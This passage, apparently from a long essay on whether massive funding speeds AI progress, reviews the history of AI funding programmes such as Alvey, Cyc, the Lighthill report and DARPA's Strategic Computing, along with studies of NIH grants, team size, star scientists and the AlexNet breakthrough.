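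Even so, Alvey largely met its technical objectives and revived British AI. *Contemporary Cybernetics* summarises an evaluation by the consultant Erik Arnold, which found that before the programme Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department capable of the research. The Scientist's *Alvey provides model for collaboration* credits the programme with attracting leading scientists back to Britain. A worldwide boom would not have the same effect, because scientists moving between countries do not increase the number worldwide.

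Alvey did not make British computer companies more competitive, although the government had given this as its main reason for funding the programme. Their market shares fell during the programme, and foreign companies bought all or part of several major firms. Georghiou reports that few companies were willing or able to use the research, and that academics were especially critical of their industrial partners. The companies might have declined just as fast without Alvey. But because its sponsors had promised an industrial recovery, there was a sense of failure even though the research was good.

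### One approach or several

Cyc pursued a single approach for an unusually long time. Its founder, Doug Lenat, thought that AI programs made foolish mistakes because they lacked everyday knowledge, and proposed to have people write that knowledge down in logical form. He expected that after about 2,000 person-years of this work, Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers. MCC supported the project until 1994, when the consortium was falling apart and a private company took Cyc over.

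Communications of the ACM reports that Cyc has grown to 30 million rules and that the company still licenses it to customers. It never fulfilled Lenat's vision, partly because its developers could not make such a large body of knowledge consistent. They had decades to solve this problem, so lack of time was probably not the main obstacle. More money might only have brought them to the same problem sooner, although finding it sooner would have been useful.

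After the Fifth Generation project, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, took a more varied approach in Real World Computing, which began in 1992. It planned to support several research strategies and select the most promising at a mid-term review, and it did not promise even a prototype computer. *Effectiveness of Japan's government sponsored research project* (Nakamura, 2002) compared the programme's first six years with the Fifth Generation project and found that Real World Computing did well on citations of its papers. The companies that took part also seem to have obtained more patents, because the research helped their other work.

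The same ministry ran both programmes on similar budgets, which makes this an unusually close comparison between a single plan and a varied one. It is still weak evidence, because papers from the 1990s had more researchers available to cite them than papers from the 1980s, and citations are a poor measure of progress toward AGI. Nakamura also worked at a research institute linked to the ministry.

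The European Union's Human Brain Project met resistance from neuroscientists when it tried to narrow their field. It began in 2013 with a plan to spend more than €1 billion over ten years, mainly on simulating the human brain, which was meant to benefit medicine and computing. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They objected that the project was too narrow, had dropped research on cognition from its core, and was not open about how it made decisions. If it did not reform, they wanted the money to go to individual researchers.

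A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of Germany's Jülich research centre, largely agreed with them in March 2015. It found that the project's coordinator belonged to both the bodies that ran the project and the boards that advised it. The committee recommended new governance and returning cognitive neuroscience to the core of the project. The project dissolved its small executive committee and put more effort into shared tools for other scientists. By 2023 it had produced detailed brain atlases, an online research platform and computers modelled on nerve cells, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

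This case supports the 2009 participants' fears about single approaches and the treatment of dissent, except that the dissenters won most of the argument within a year. Many had jobs and grants that did not depend on the project. A sponsor that paid nearly everyone in a field would be much harder to challenge.

### ALPAC and Lighthill

US agencies had funded machine translation research since the 1950s, largely because they wanted to read Russian documents. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, recounts that American funding then dried up. The committee had favoured continued research in linguistics and tools to help human translators,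 and groups in Canada and Europe kept working on machine translation.

British AI suffered a similar setback in 1973. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. According to Communications of the ACM, the council wanted a justification for ending its support of Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but opposed uniting them in a general science of machine intelligence. Georghiou adds that Lighthill thought real benefits were at least 25 years away.

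By the early 1980s AI had almost disappeared from British universities. When researchers helped plan Alvey, they called their field "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the reputation that Lighthill had given AI. The government then had to pay to rebuild a research community that it had allowed to shrink. There is no sign that the cuts left researchers freer to do good work, as they should have if funding had been holding British AI back.

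Outside Britain the field kept growing. Membership of SIGART, the AI section of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Congress had meanwhile required DARPA to fund only research with a direct military purpose, which hurt a few leading laboratories that were used to generous grants with few conditions. But by then many smaller groups at other universities were also studying AI. Membership measures interest rather than progress, and the leading laboratories may have lost important work. Still, these figures contradict the common story that AI as a whole had a "winter" in the 1970s.

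### The collapse of the late 1980s

The next collapse was broader because companies withdrew as well as governments. Businesses had bought expert systems hoping to replace scarce specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, reported that two of its systems saved more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford to do the same. The boom had made this harder by driving up AI specialists' pay. Cheaper workstations also replaced the special computers that several companies had built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Most of the start-ups from the early 1980s closed.

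Government support fell partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Efforts to reduce the federal deficit cut Strategic Computing's budget in 1986 and 1987. Then Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that expert systems rested on any general principles, took over DARPA's computing office. He gave contractors 15 minutes or less to defend their funding, and told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no support for their general tools after their current contracts ended. DARPA turned to fast computers for scientific problems such as weather prediction.

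DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later cancelled the pilot's assistant. But Carnegie Mellon continued its own research on self-driving vehicles, and companies kept using expert systems built for particular jobs. MIT found commercial partners for its speech research. Other researchers worked on learning from data under names such as "pattern recognition". In 1994 the US Department of Commerce estimated worldwide sales of AI systems at about $900 million. AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

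Schwartz's main technical judgment also held up well. The general expert systems that DARPA stopped funding were not close to working, and today's leading models are not based on their descendants. Ending those projects probably delayed AI very little. The wider loss of funding and reputation may have delayed it more, because it also affected people with better ideas.

### Can a boom cost time overall?

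Some people argue that overfunding sets a field back by causing disappointment. Researchers who want a large budget have to promise impressive results by a certain date. When they miss it, sponsors lose confidence in the whole field and cut good projects along with bad ones. Students choose other subjects, and the field ends up smaller than it would have been with steady growth.

Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, warned of something like this in 1984, while funding was still plentiful. In his worst case, which he called unlikely, within five years Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation project, companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. Much of this came true. Because McDermott gave the warning in advance, it is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. Roland and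 Shiman describe the same pressure from the sponsor's side: to get $1 billion from Congress, "one has to promise a lot".

The boom also drew academics into business, an effect that one of the 2009 participants feared massive funding would have. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, helped to found three companies, and much of his research group joined Teknowledge. Researchers learned from some of this work what expert systems could not do, but they also had to spend time on customers, investors and products.

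However, disappointment and cuts can happen without a boom, because slow progress on a small budget can also exhaust a sponsor's patience. Machine translation and British AI lost their funding even though their budgets had never been on the scale of the 1980s. Researchers had made extravagant promises on modest budgets too. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years.

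For a boom to delay progress overall, the cuts must also be deep and long enough to cancel what the field gained. In the earlier example, that took seven years. The histories of the 1980s describe a steep fall from the peak, but they do not show that research effort fell below what it would have been without the boom. Books mentioned AI less than a third as often in 2010 as they had at the peak, but this overstates the decline in research because many researchers had stopped using the name.

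The cuts may also have fallen mostly on the wrong approach. The main AI textbooks of the 1980s ignored or dismissed neural networks, which a few researchers kept developing with little money. If these researchers lost less than the builders of expert systems, the collapse delayed AGI by less than the fall in funding suggests. A boom probably set back certain laboratories and careers, but there is no proof that it set back AI as a whole.

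### The limits of case histories

Nobody can test how the 1980s would have gone without the extra money. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, points out that governments don't need to support joint research that companies would have done anyway. Japan's celebrated chip project of the 1970s and 1980s cost ¥130 billion, of which the government paid 22 per cent. Japanese companies led the world in chips afterwards, but since they paid most of the cost, they might have done much of the work without a subsidy.

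Hindsight also makes it easy to imagine better uses for the money. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, contrasts Strategic Computing, which spent huge sums on AI, with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no funding. But the web runs on the internet, which grew out of earlier DARPA-funded research, so a project that looks cheap may depend on expensive work that somebody else funded years before.

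Failures also tend to be more memorable than successes. The 2009 participants cited the Fifth Generation project, while PIPS is far less famous even though its results went into products. People sometimes stop counting a technique as AI once it works. Allen Newell, another founder of the field, helped design a system for running an aircraft carrier and later insisted that it contained no AI. But sponsors have reasons to hide their failures. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's successes for Congress. The set of programmes people remember is therefore biased in both directions.

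Verdicts also depend on when people make them. In 1993 the self-driving vehicle looked like a clear failure. *ARPA and SCI* links that research to a DARPA competition for driverless vehicles in the 2000s, and that competition to the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. This does not prove that the early spending was necessary, but a review at the end of the programme could not have counted the later benefit.

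The most important limit is that sponsors in the 1980s could not buy the computing power or labelled data that later methods needed. Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) records a meeting that year at which expert-systems pioneers discussed what had changed since the 1980s. Reid Smith, who had worked on AI at the oil-services company Schlumberger, said that computing power had increased 10,000-fold, and by much more with specialised chips. He had also never seen enough labelled examples in the 1980s to train a modern system. Feigenbaum recalled building a program for lung disease from about 215 cases, each with a doctor's explanation, whereas modern methods might need 100,000 examples.

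Adjusted for inflation, the survey's $100 billion a year is about 550 times Strategic Computing's average annual spending. Even if a sponsor in the 1980s had used that money to buy 550 times as much computing power, it would have had only about an eighteenth of what it needed to close a 10,000-fold gap. It would also have had no internet from which to collect the data. Developers can now buy both the computing power and the data, so the failures of the 1980s are weak evidence about what a very large budget would achieve today.

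## Comparative studies of research funding outside AI

Every year, grant agencies fund some researchers and turn down others who are almost as good. Comparing the two groups is closer to an experiment than studying the history of a single programme, which can't show what would have happened without it. Most studies that make this comparison concern the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Several find that extra money added very little to research output, but none finds that it lowered total output.

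People also argue that massive funding slows progress in medicine. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think-tank, asks whether medical science would have advanced faster if the NIH had not spent its money, which came to $54 billion in 2024. The answer depends on what the grants add.

### Applicants near the cut-off

Reviewers score each application to the NIH, and the agency mostly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. An applicant who narrowly misses the cut-off is probably about as good as one who narrowly makes it. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used this fact in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* to study all applications for standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 per cent.

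Many of the researchers whom the NIH turned down found money elsewhere, such as from a charity or another agency, so the very low return in the study partly reflects a comparison between two funded groups. If the government abolished all NIH grants at once, researchers could not all replace the money this way. The effect of one grant therefore probably understates the effect of the whole budget.

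Jacob and Lefgren also counted only the applicants' own papers. In *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022), Sattari, Bae and colleagues matched payroll records from 72 US university campuses with biomedical publications, and followed everyone who had worked on a grant, including students and technicians. Each extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers, most of which did not have the lead researcher as an author. At that rate, $1.7 million would produce about 14 more papers.

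The percentage return was still small. The average laboratory spent $362,000 a year directly on research, and its people published about 27 papers. An extra $100,000 raised spending by 28 per cent and publications by 3 per cent, which gives an elasticity of about 0.1. The true elasticity is probably higher, because many of these people also had other funding, so the $100,000 was a smaller share of their total. The average citation rate hardly changed, which suggests that the laboratories did not get the extra papers by publishing weaker work.

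Some grants seem to have had no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that young Russian medical researchers who won a grant did not increase their output any more than rejected applicants did. Pooling these data with data from similar studies in the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small positive effect, but the paper attributes it to productive young scientists maturing, not to the money.

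*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* warns that the cut-off method doesn't fit many funding schemes, because programme staff can fund a lower-scoring application over a higher-scoring one. Winners near the line may then differ from losers in ways that their scores don't reveal. In the NIH training programme the paper examines, reviewers' recommendations predicted later scientific success better than the staff's choices did.

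### NIH money and company patents

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied whole areas of research instead of individual scientists. Each area combined a disease with a scientific topic, such as cancer and cell signalling. Some areas were luckier than others near the funding cut-off. An area with ten applications close to it could expect about five grants, so if it got seven, it had a windfall of two grants, or about $3 million. The windfalls looked random, since an area that had one in a given year was no more likely to have extra funding the year before or after.

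An additional $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or roughly one for every two or three grants. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH meant to fund, so studies limited to the target disease miss much of the benefit.

Public research might only replace work that companies would have paid for themselves. To check, Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents on related subjects, including those that did not cite NIH-funded research. If public money had displaced private research, this total should barely have changed. Instead, it rose with NIH funding, with an elasticity of about 0.53 after detailed adjustments for differences between areas and years. For patents that directly cited NIH-funded work, the elasticity was 0.78. AI researchers' answers in the 2022 survey implied an elasticity of 0.62 for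 their own field.

Patents are only a rough measure of medical progress. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5 per cent of the grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. The estimates for patents held by the grant-holders themselves were negative but too imprecise to show harm. Companies may also have moved research into the lucky areas from other areas, in which case medicine as a whole gained less than the lucky areas did.

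### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress doubled the NIH's budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then almost stopped increasing it. Universities had hired staff and built laboratories during the increase, and their researchers needed grants. The share of applications that succeeded fell from about 30 per cent to about 20 per cent by 2006.

Part of this squeeze came from the timing of multi-year grants. Suppose an agency runs 400 four-year grants and awards 100 new ones each year. If its budget doubles overnight, it can award 500 grants in the first year. But existing grants then tie up most of its money, so it can award only 100 in each of the next three years, even though its budget hasn't fallen. The NIH's budget grew over five years, which softened the effect but didn't remove it.

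More competition also takes time away from research. At a success rate of 30 per cent, scientists write 3.3 applications for each grant they win, and at 20 per cent they write five. In Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants*, a former NIH official says the system has become "hyper-competitive" and recalls that about 60 per cent of applications succeeded in the late 1940s and 1950s, which is about 1.7 applications per grant.

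The doubling of the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 did not leave medical research worse off than before, although the episode resembles the boom and disappointment that sceptics fear from massive funding. Inflation reduced the budget's purchasing power after 2003, but it stayed above its 1998 level. The doubling did harm young scientists who trained during the growth years and then found too few grants. A slower increase to the same level would probably have avoided much of this harm.

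### How much goes into higher pay?

New scientists take years to train, so funders who suddenly increase spending must compete for existing ones. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found in US pay data that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee therefore concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme that appears to raise the amount of research by 10 per cent would then actually raise it by about 7 or 8 per cent.

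When a publicly funded programme raises scientists' wages, companies outside it have to pay the higher wages too, so they do less research. But when scientists only change employers, total progress falls only if their new work is less useful than their old work.

Comparisons between grant winners and unsuccessful applicants can't detect funding lost to higher wages, because both groups pay the same wages. Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas within the same year, so a rise in pay across all of medicine would not show up in their results either. The return on a large increase in the total budget is therefore probably lower than these studies suggest.

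### Administration, waste and misconduct

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and research agencies, has surveyed lead researchers on federal grants several times since 2005. The researchers reported that administrative tasks, including writing proposals, took up between 42 and 44 per cent of their time for federally funded research.

This supports the 2009 participants' complaint, but the burden would have to take up half of all working time to cancel out a doubling of staff. At 43 per cent, doubling staff from 100 to 200 researchers would yield the work of 114 without that burden, though higher pay could turn that small gain into a loss.

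Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used a survey that asked professors at about 150 US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay $68 to avoid an hour of administration, but only 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding. At these rates, an hour of administration offsets $680 of funding, so a grant of $200,000 a year would be worth nothing to a professor if it brought six more hours of administration a week. The choices were hypothetical, and they measure professors' preferences rather than the loss to science. They suggest that a well-funded but bureaucratic programme could have trouble attracting researchers who already have enough funding.

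*Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* covers 5,143 grants from the NIH's mental health institute, worth $9.85 billion, on which institutions charged an average overhead rate of 47.9 per cent. Grants with higher overhead rates produced slightly more, with 0.3 more publications and 20 per cent higher odds of a patent for each 10 per cent increase in the rate. The overhead may not have caused the difference, because universities with expensive buildings and support staff may attract better scientists. But there is no sign in the data that overhead made research less productive.

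Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, checked 27,016 large NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2014 and found that only 2.4 per cent had no publication within five years. Few of these grants were therefore wasted in the sense of producing no papers, although a published paper can also be useless.

None of these studies tests whether larger budgets lead to more misconduct, so they can't show whether the participant who expected massive funding to bring corruption was right. Their methods would also partly hide misconduct, because a fabricated paper counts as output until somebody exposes it.

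### A few large grants or many small ones

Several participants in 2009 wanted modest grants for many groups. Fortin and Currie (2013) tested the same idea in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, using data on 374 Canadian university researchers in three disciplines. They compared each researcher's grants from the main national science council over four years with the researcher's published papers and the citations those papers later received.

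The table gives the elasticity of each measure with respect to grant size, so a value below 1 means larger grants produced less per dollar.

| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

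A value of 0.4 means that a grant twice as large is associated with 32 per cent more publications. The only value above 1 is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Better researchers probably win larger grants, so the table may overstate the effect of funding.

Two small grants produced 20 per cent more highly cited papers than one grant of twice the size. The best paper from a researcher with one large grant also received, on average, 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from a pair with half the money each. Researchers whose grants grew over the next four years did not publish noticeably more. Researchers who hold several grants may also trade quality for quantity, a pattern that *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* reports at one leading US institution.

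The case for many small grants is weaker if a funder can tell who will use the money best. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that, within a broad field, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th, given the same money and time. In their model, moving the existing money and time to the right people would raise scientific output by about 160 per cent, the same gain as a 40 per cent larger budget distributed as it is now. The 160 and 40 per cent figures are hard to reconcile, because they assume that 40 per cent more money and time would raise a researcher's output by only 40 per cent. They call their results plausible upper bounds, and the estimates rest on researchers' beliefs about their own productivity.

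Fortin and Currie found no sign that review panels could pick out researchers who were about to become more productive. If that is generally true, a funder can't get most of the gains in Bertolotti's model, and spreading the money is the safer choice. But the grants they studied paid for expenses such as supplies, students and fieldwork, not major equipment, and they accept that some very large projects, such as the Human Genome Project, had a real impact.

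### Funding that allows failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. Four years later, after the project had worked, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the method in 2007.

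In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether a different kind of funding would encourage more such gambles. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. Standard NIH grants ran for three to five years, paid for a specified project, and were hard to renew after a failure. The team compared 69 Hughes scientists with 348 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes scientists.

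Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers than they would have without the appointment, according to the team's preferred estimate. The number of papers among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 96 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that drew less attention than any of their earlier work. These failures make it less likely that the foundation had simply picked people who were about to succeed, although the team could not rule that out.

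The advantage appeared only after four or five years, so a study that stopped then would have found almost no advantage. Jacob and Lefgren's five-year follow-up may therefore miss some of the benefit of grants, particularly for ambitious work.

These results only partly support the sceptics. They confirm that close supervision can discourage original research, as Warren argued about the fixed milestones of Japan's Fifth Generation project. But Hughes scientists also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Large budgets and intellectual freedom worked well together. This combination might be hard to repeat across a whole field, because Hughes chose exceptional scientists and asked other leading scientists to spend time reviewing their work.

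### The price of changing direction

A funder with a favourite approach has to persuade scientists to adopt it. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared scientists whose proposals for such grants were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their work moved closer to what the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

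Scientists mostly applied for funding when the subject was already close to their own. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) summarises Myers's finding that this closeness mattered far more than the sum on offer. Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change research direction by 30 per cent, measured by how much a new project differed from earlier work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports the result from an earlier draft, in which even a small change of direction required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

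Paying scientists to change direction is expensive, which makes it harder for modest funding to draw a whole field into one approach. But at $4 million each, a budget of $100 billion a year could pay for 25,000 scientists to switch in a single year, more than most fields employ. The danger of a field relying on one approach therefore grows with the budget, and people used to ordinary grants may underestimate it.

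Redirecting scientists isn't necessarily wasteful. The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

### Companies that do research together

The Fifth Generation project was one of many research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara gathered data on almost all of the consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, and had enough information to analyse about 145. They counted the members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project. They also accounted for members' spending, to distinguish more productive research from a greater amount of research.

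Consortia did better when their members had more to learn from one another and when they concentrated on basic research. They did somewhat worse when their members sold competing products, though this pattern was less certain. By these standards, the Fifth Generation project had the advantage of doing basic research but the handicap of relying on engineers from rival computer makers. Its budget of ¥54 billion was more than five times the consortium average. The result for basic research is based on ratings of only 53 consortia, and patents are a poor measure of projects that give their results away.

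This evidence suggests that the sponsor of a large joint programme should choose partners who can use each other's knowledge without losing sales by sharing it. It doesn't support a general objection to such programmes. Today's leading AI developers would find it difficult to work as a consortium, because they know a lot that would help one another but compete for the same customers.

### What may be different in AI

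Most of these studies concern university laboratories, where staff are the main expense. In the medical laboratories that Sattari and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of any extra direct spending went to staff. At Anthropic, staff and miscellaneous costs together made up 30 per cent of spending in 2025. If 30 per cent of the extra money for staff went to higher pay, a medical laboratory would lose about 22 per cent of its budget increase that way. A company that divided new money as Anthropic divided its budget would lose at most 9 per cent.

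Dividing money into small grants also works less well when research requires expensive equipment. A Canadian ecologist can do useful work on $25,000 a year, but if a sponsor divided the $500 million cost of a leading AI training run among 1,000 laboratories, none could test an idea at full scale.

Private companies can avoid some of the problems of public grants because they don't need a panel's approval to change course, and a manager can move researchers to a new project without offering each of them $4 million. A company can therefore leave a bad approach quickly, but a single executive can also move hundreds of people to the wrong project.

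AI companies also keep more of their results secret than NIH-funded scientists do. Because those scientists published their work, NIH funding could lead to patents for diseases it had not targeted. AI as a whole may therefore get less from each dollar than medicine does, even if the company that makes a discovery gets more.

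## Whether breakthroughs depend on a few researchers

Many participants in the 2009 survey thought AGI needed breakthroughs from "just a few dedicated, capable researchers", and Goertzel and colleagues reported this as a reason massive funding would not matter much. Studies of grants can't settle whether the participants were right, because they mostly measure ordinary output, while a field's future might depend on a handful of papers out of many thousands.

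Suppose N people in a field can have decisive ideas, and each has an average of b a year. The field then gets N × b decisive ideas a year, which money can increase by raising either N or b. N stays fixed only if a sponsor can't train new people to join the group or attract them from other fields. b stays fixed only if the existing members already have all the time, equipment and help they can use. In the earlier example, where only ten people matter, N is fixed but money could still raise b. So even if very few people make breakthroughs, a large budget could still lead to more breakthroughs.

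### A few authors write many of the papers

Scientific output is spread very unevenly among researchers. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of 6,891 chemists and the contributions of 1,325 physicists, and found that the number of people with n publications was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 1,000 chemists with one paper, there would be about 250 with two and ten with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, Lotka's law implies that authors with at least ten make up about 6 per cent of the total and write about 45 per cent of the papers. Citations and grants are also very unevenly spread, as Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

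But Lotka's law describes proportions, so if a field grows tenfold and the law still holds, it will have ten times as many people with ten papers and ten times as many with fifty. The number of top researchers stays fixed only if the newcomers are weaker than the people already there. They could be weaker in a sudden boom, since the most committed researchers presumably joined when there was little money.

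Funding also causes part of the unevenness. A scientist who does well early wins grants, hires students and puts their name on the students' papers. Counting papers therefore exaggerates how much of the difference comes from talent.

### When a star scientist dies

Economists can use deaths to study what happens to a field when it loses a leading researcher. In 2010 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

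The 2019 study looked at whole subfields. Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the profession, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which those 452 had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had survived. After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The counts exclude the star's own papers, so a subfield may still have lost output overall.

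The new work was unusually good. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They studied its central topics using ideas from other areas, but seldom overturned its accepted findings.

Few of the stars had been in a position to keep these outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield. After a star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18 per cent where the star's grants had been above the median, compared with about 1 per cent where they had been below it. Well-funded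 stars differ from others in many ways, so the money may not be the cause. Still, a sponsor who gives most of a field's budget to its few best researchers should worry about discouraging other talented people from entering the field.

These results are evidence against the idea that breakthroughs depend on a fixed group of researchers, at least in medicine, because other capable people entered the field within a few years. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very expensive equipment, such as particle physics. AGI research in 2009 resembled pure mathematics in its small teams, and today's leading AI laboratories are closer to particle physics in their expensive equipment.

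### Small teams and disruptive work

Several participants in 2009 wanted sponsors to fund many small groups, and the best-known evidence for this advice comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, published in *Nature* in 2019. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. For each paper, they asked whether later authors cited it alone or together with the older work that it had cited. AcaWiki, a site that summarises research, gives the formula:

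D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has replaced what came before. A negative score means later researchers mostly treat it as an addition to earlier work.

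The typical paper fell by about 70 percentiles in the ranking as teams grew from one person to 50, and the same scientists scored lower when they worked in larger teams. Evans concluded that sponsors should act like venture capitalists and fund many small, largely disconnected efforts, according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*.

Other researchers have challenged the measure. A paper with a long list of references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which lowers D whatever the quality of the idea. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli reanalysed the data to account for this and found that team size made very little difference. Among teams of eight or more, larger ones scored slightly higher.

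A low score also doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant. Wu and colleagues give the example of one of the 1995 experiments that first produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier. The experimenters won a Nobel prize, but later papers that cite the experiment also cite the theory, so it scores as a development of earlier work. AGI might likewise come from a large team that makes an old idea work.

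Team size is also a poor guide to cost, because the number of names on a paper doesn't measure the price of the equipment. In AI breakthroughs, the mismatch between team size and cost can be large.

### A small programme for an unfashionable idea

By the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together scientists from different universities for long projects, nevertheless started a programme on them under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. By most accounts the budget was a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Even at $500,000 a year each, the survey's $100 billion a year would have paid for 200,000 such programmes.

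The history of neural networks is probably the best evidence for sceptics of massive funding. A few researchers who believed in neural networks kept working on them with very little money when the approach was unpopular, and today's leading AI models are neural networks. A sponsor who had followed the advice of most experts in 2004 would have funded something else.

The money still mattered. CIFAR paid for the members to meet and gave them some freedom from other duties, while their universities paid their salaries. CIFAR had also helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, long before the programme began. The group also changed over time, as its members trained students who later led the field.

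CIFAR's programme is also remembered because the idea it supported worked. Other small programmes that supported unfashionable ideas that failed are rarely cited. One success can't show how often small grants like this succeed.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way to train many-layered neural networks by first training the layers one at a time. Their work persuaded many researchers to look at such networks again. But within a few years developers found that, with enough labelled data and computing power, they could usually train all the layers together using methods from the 1980s, so data and computing power turned out to matter more than the new method.

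### AlexNet

Three people made the breakthrough that convinced most of the field. In 2012 Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to identify the objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture, and AlexNet's were all wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry.

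They trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards designed for video games, which cost about $1,000 in total at launch. The team beat every rival by 11 percentage points, which seems to support the 2009 participants' view almost perfectly.

Other people had paid for most of what the team used. Nvidia spent about $1 billion on research and development in the financial year ending in January 2012, roughly a million times the price of the two cards. It could afford this because millions of people bought its chips to play games. Since 2007 it had provided software that let scientists use the chips for other calculations.

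The 1.2 million training pictures came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built, first at Princeton and then at Stanford. Li first planned to pay students $10 an hour to find and label the pictures, but at their pace the job would have taken about 90 years, according to Quartz's 2017 history of the dataset. The team instead hired about 49,000 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Quartz also reports that reviewers rejected Li's applications for federal grants. A larger research budget could have sped up ImageNet, but only if reviewers had recognised its value.

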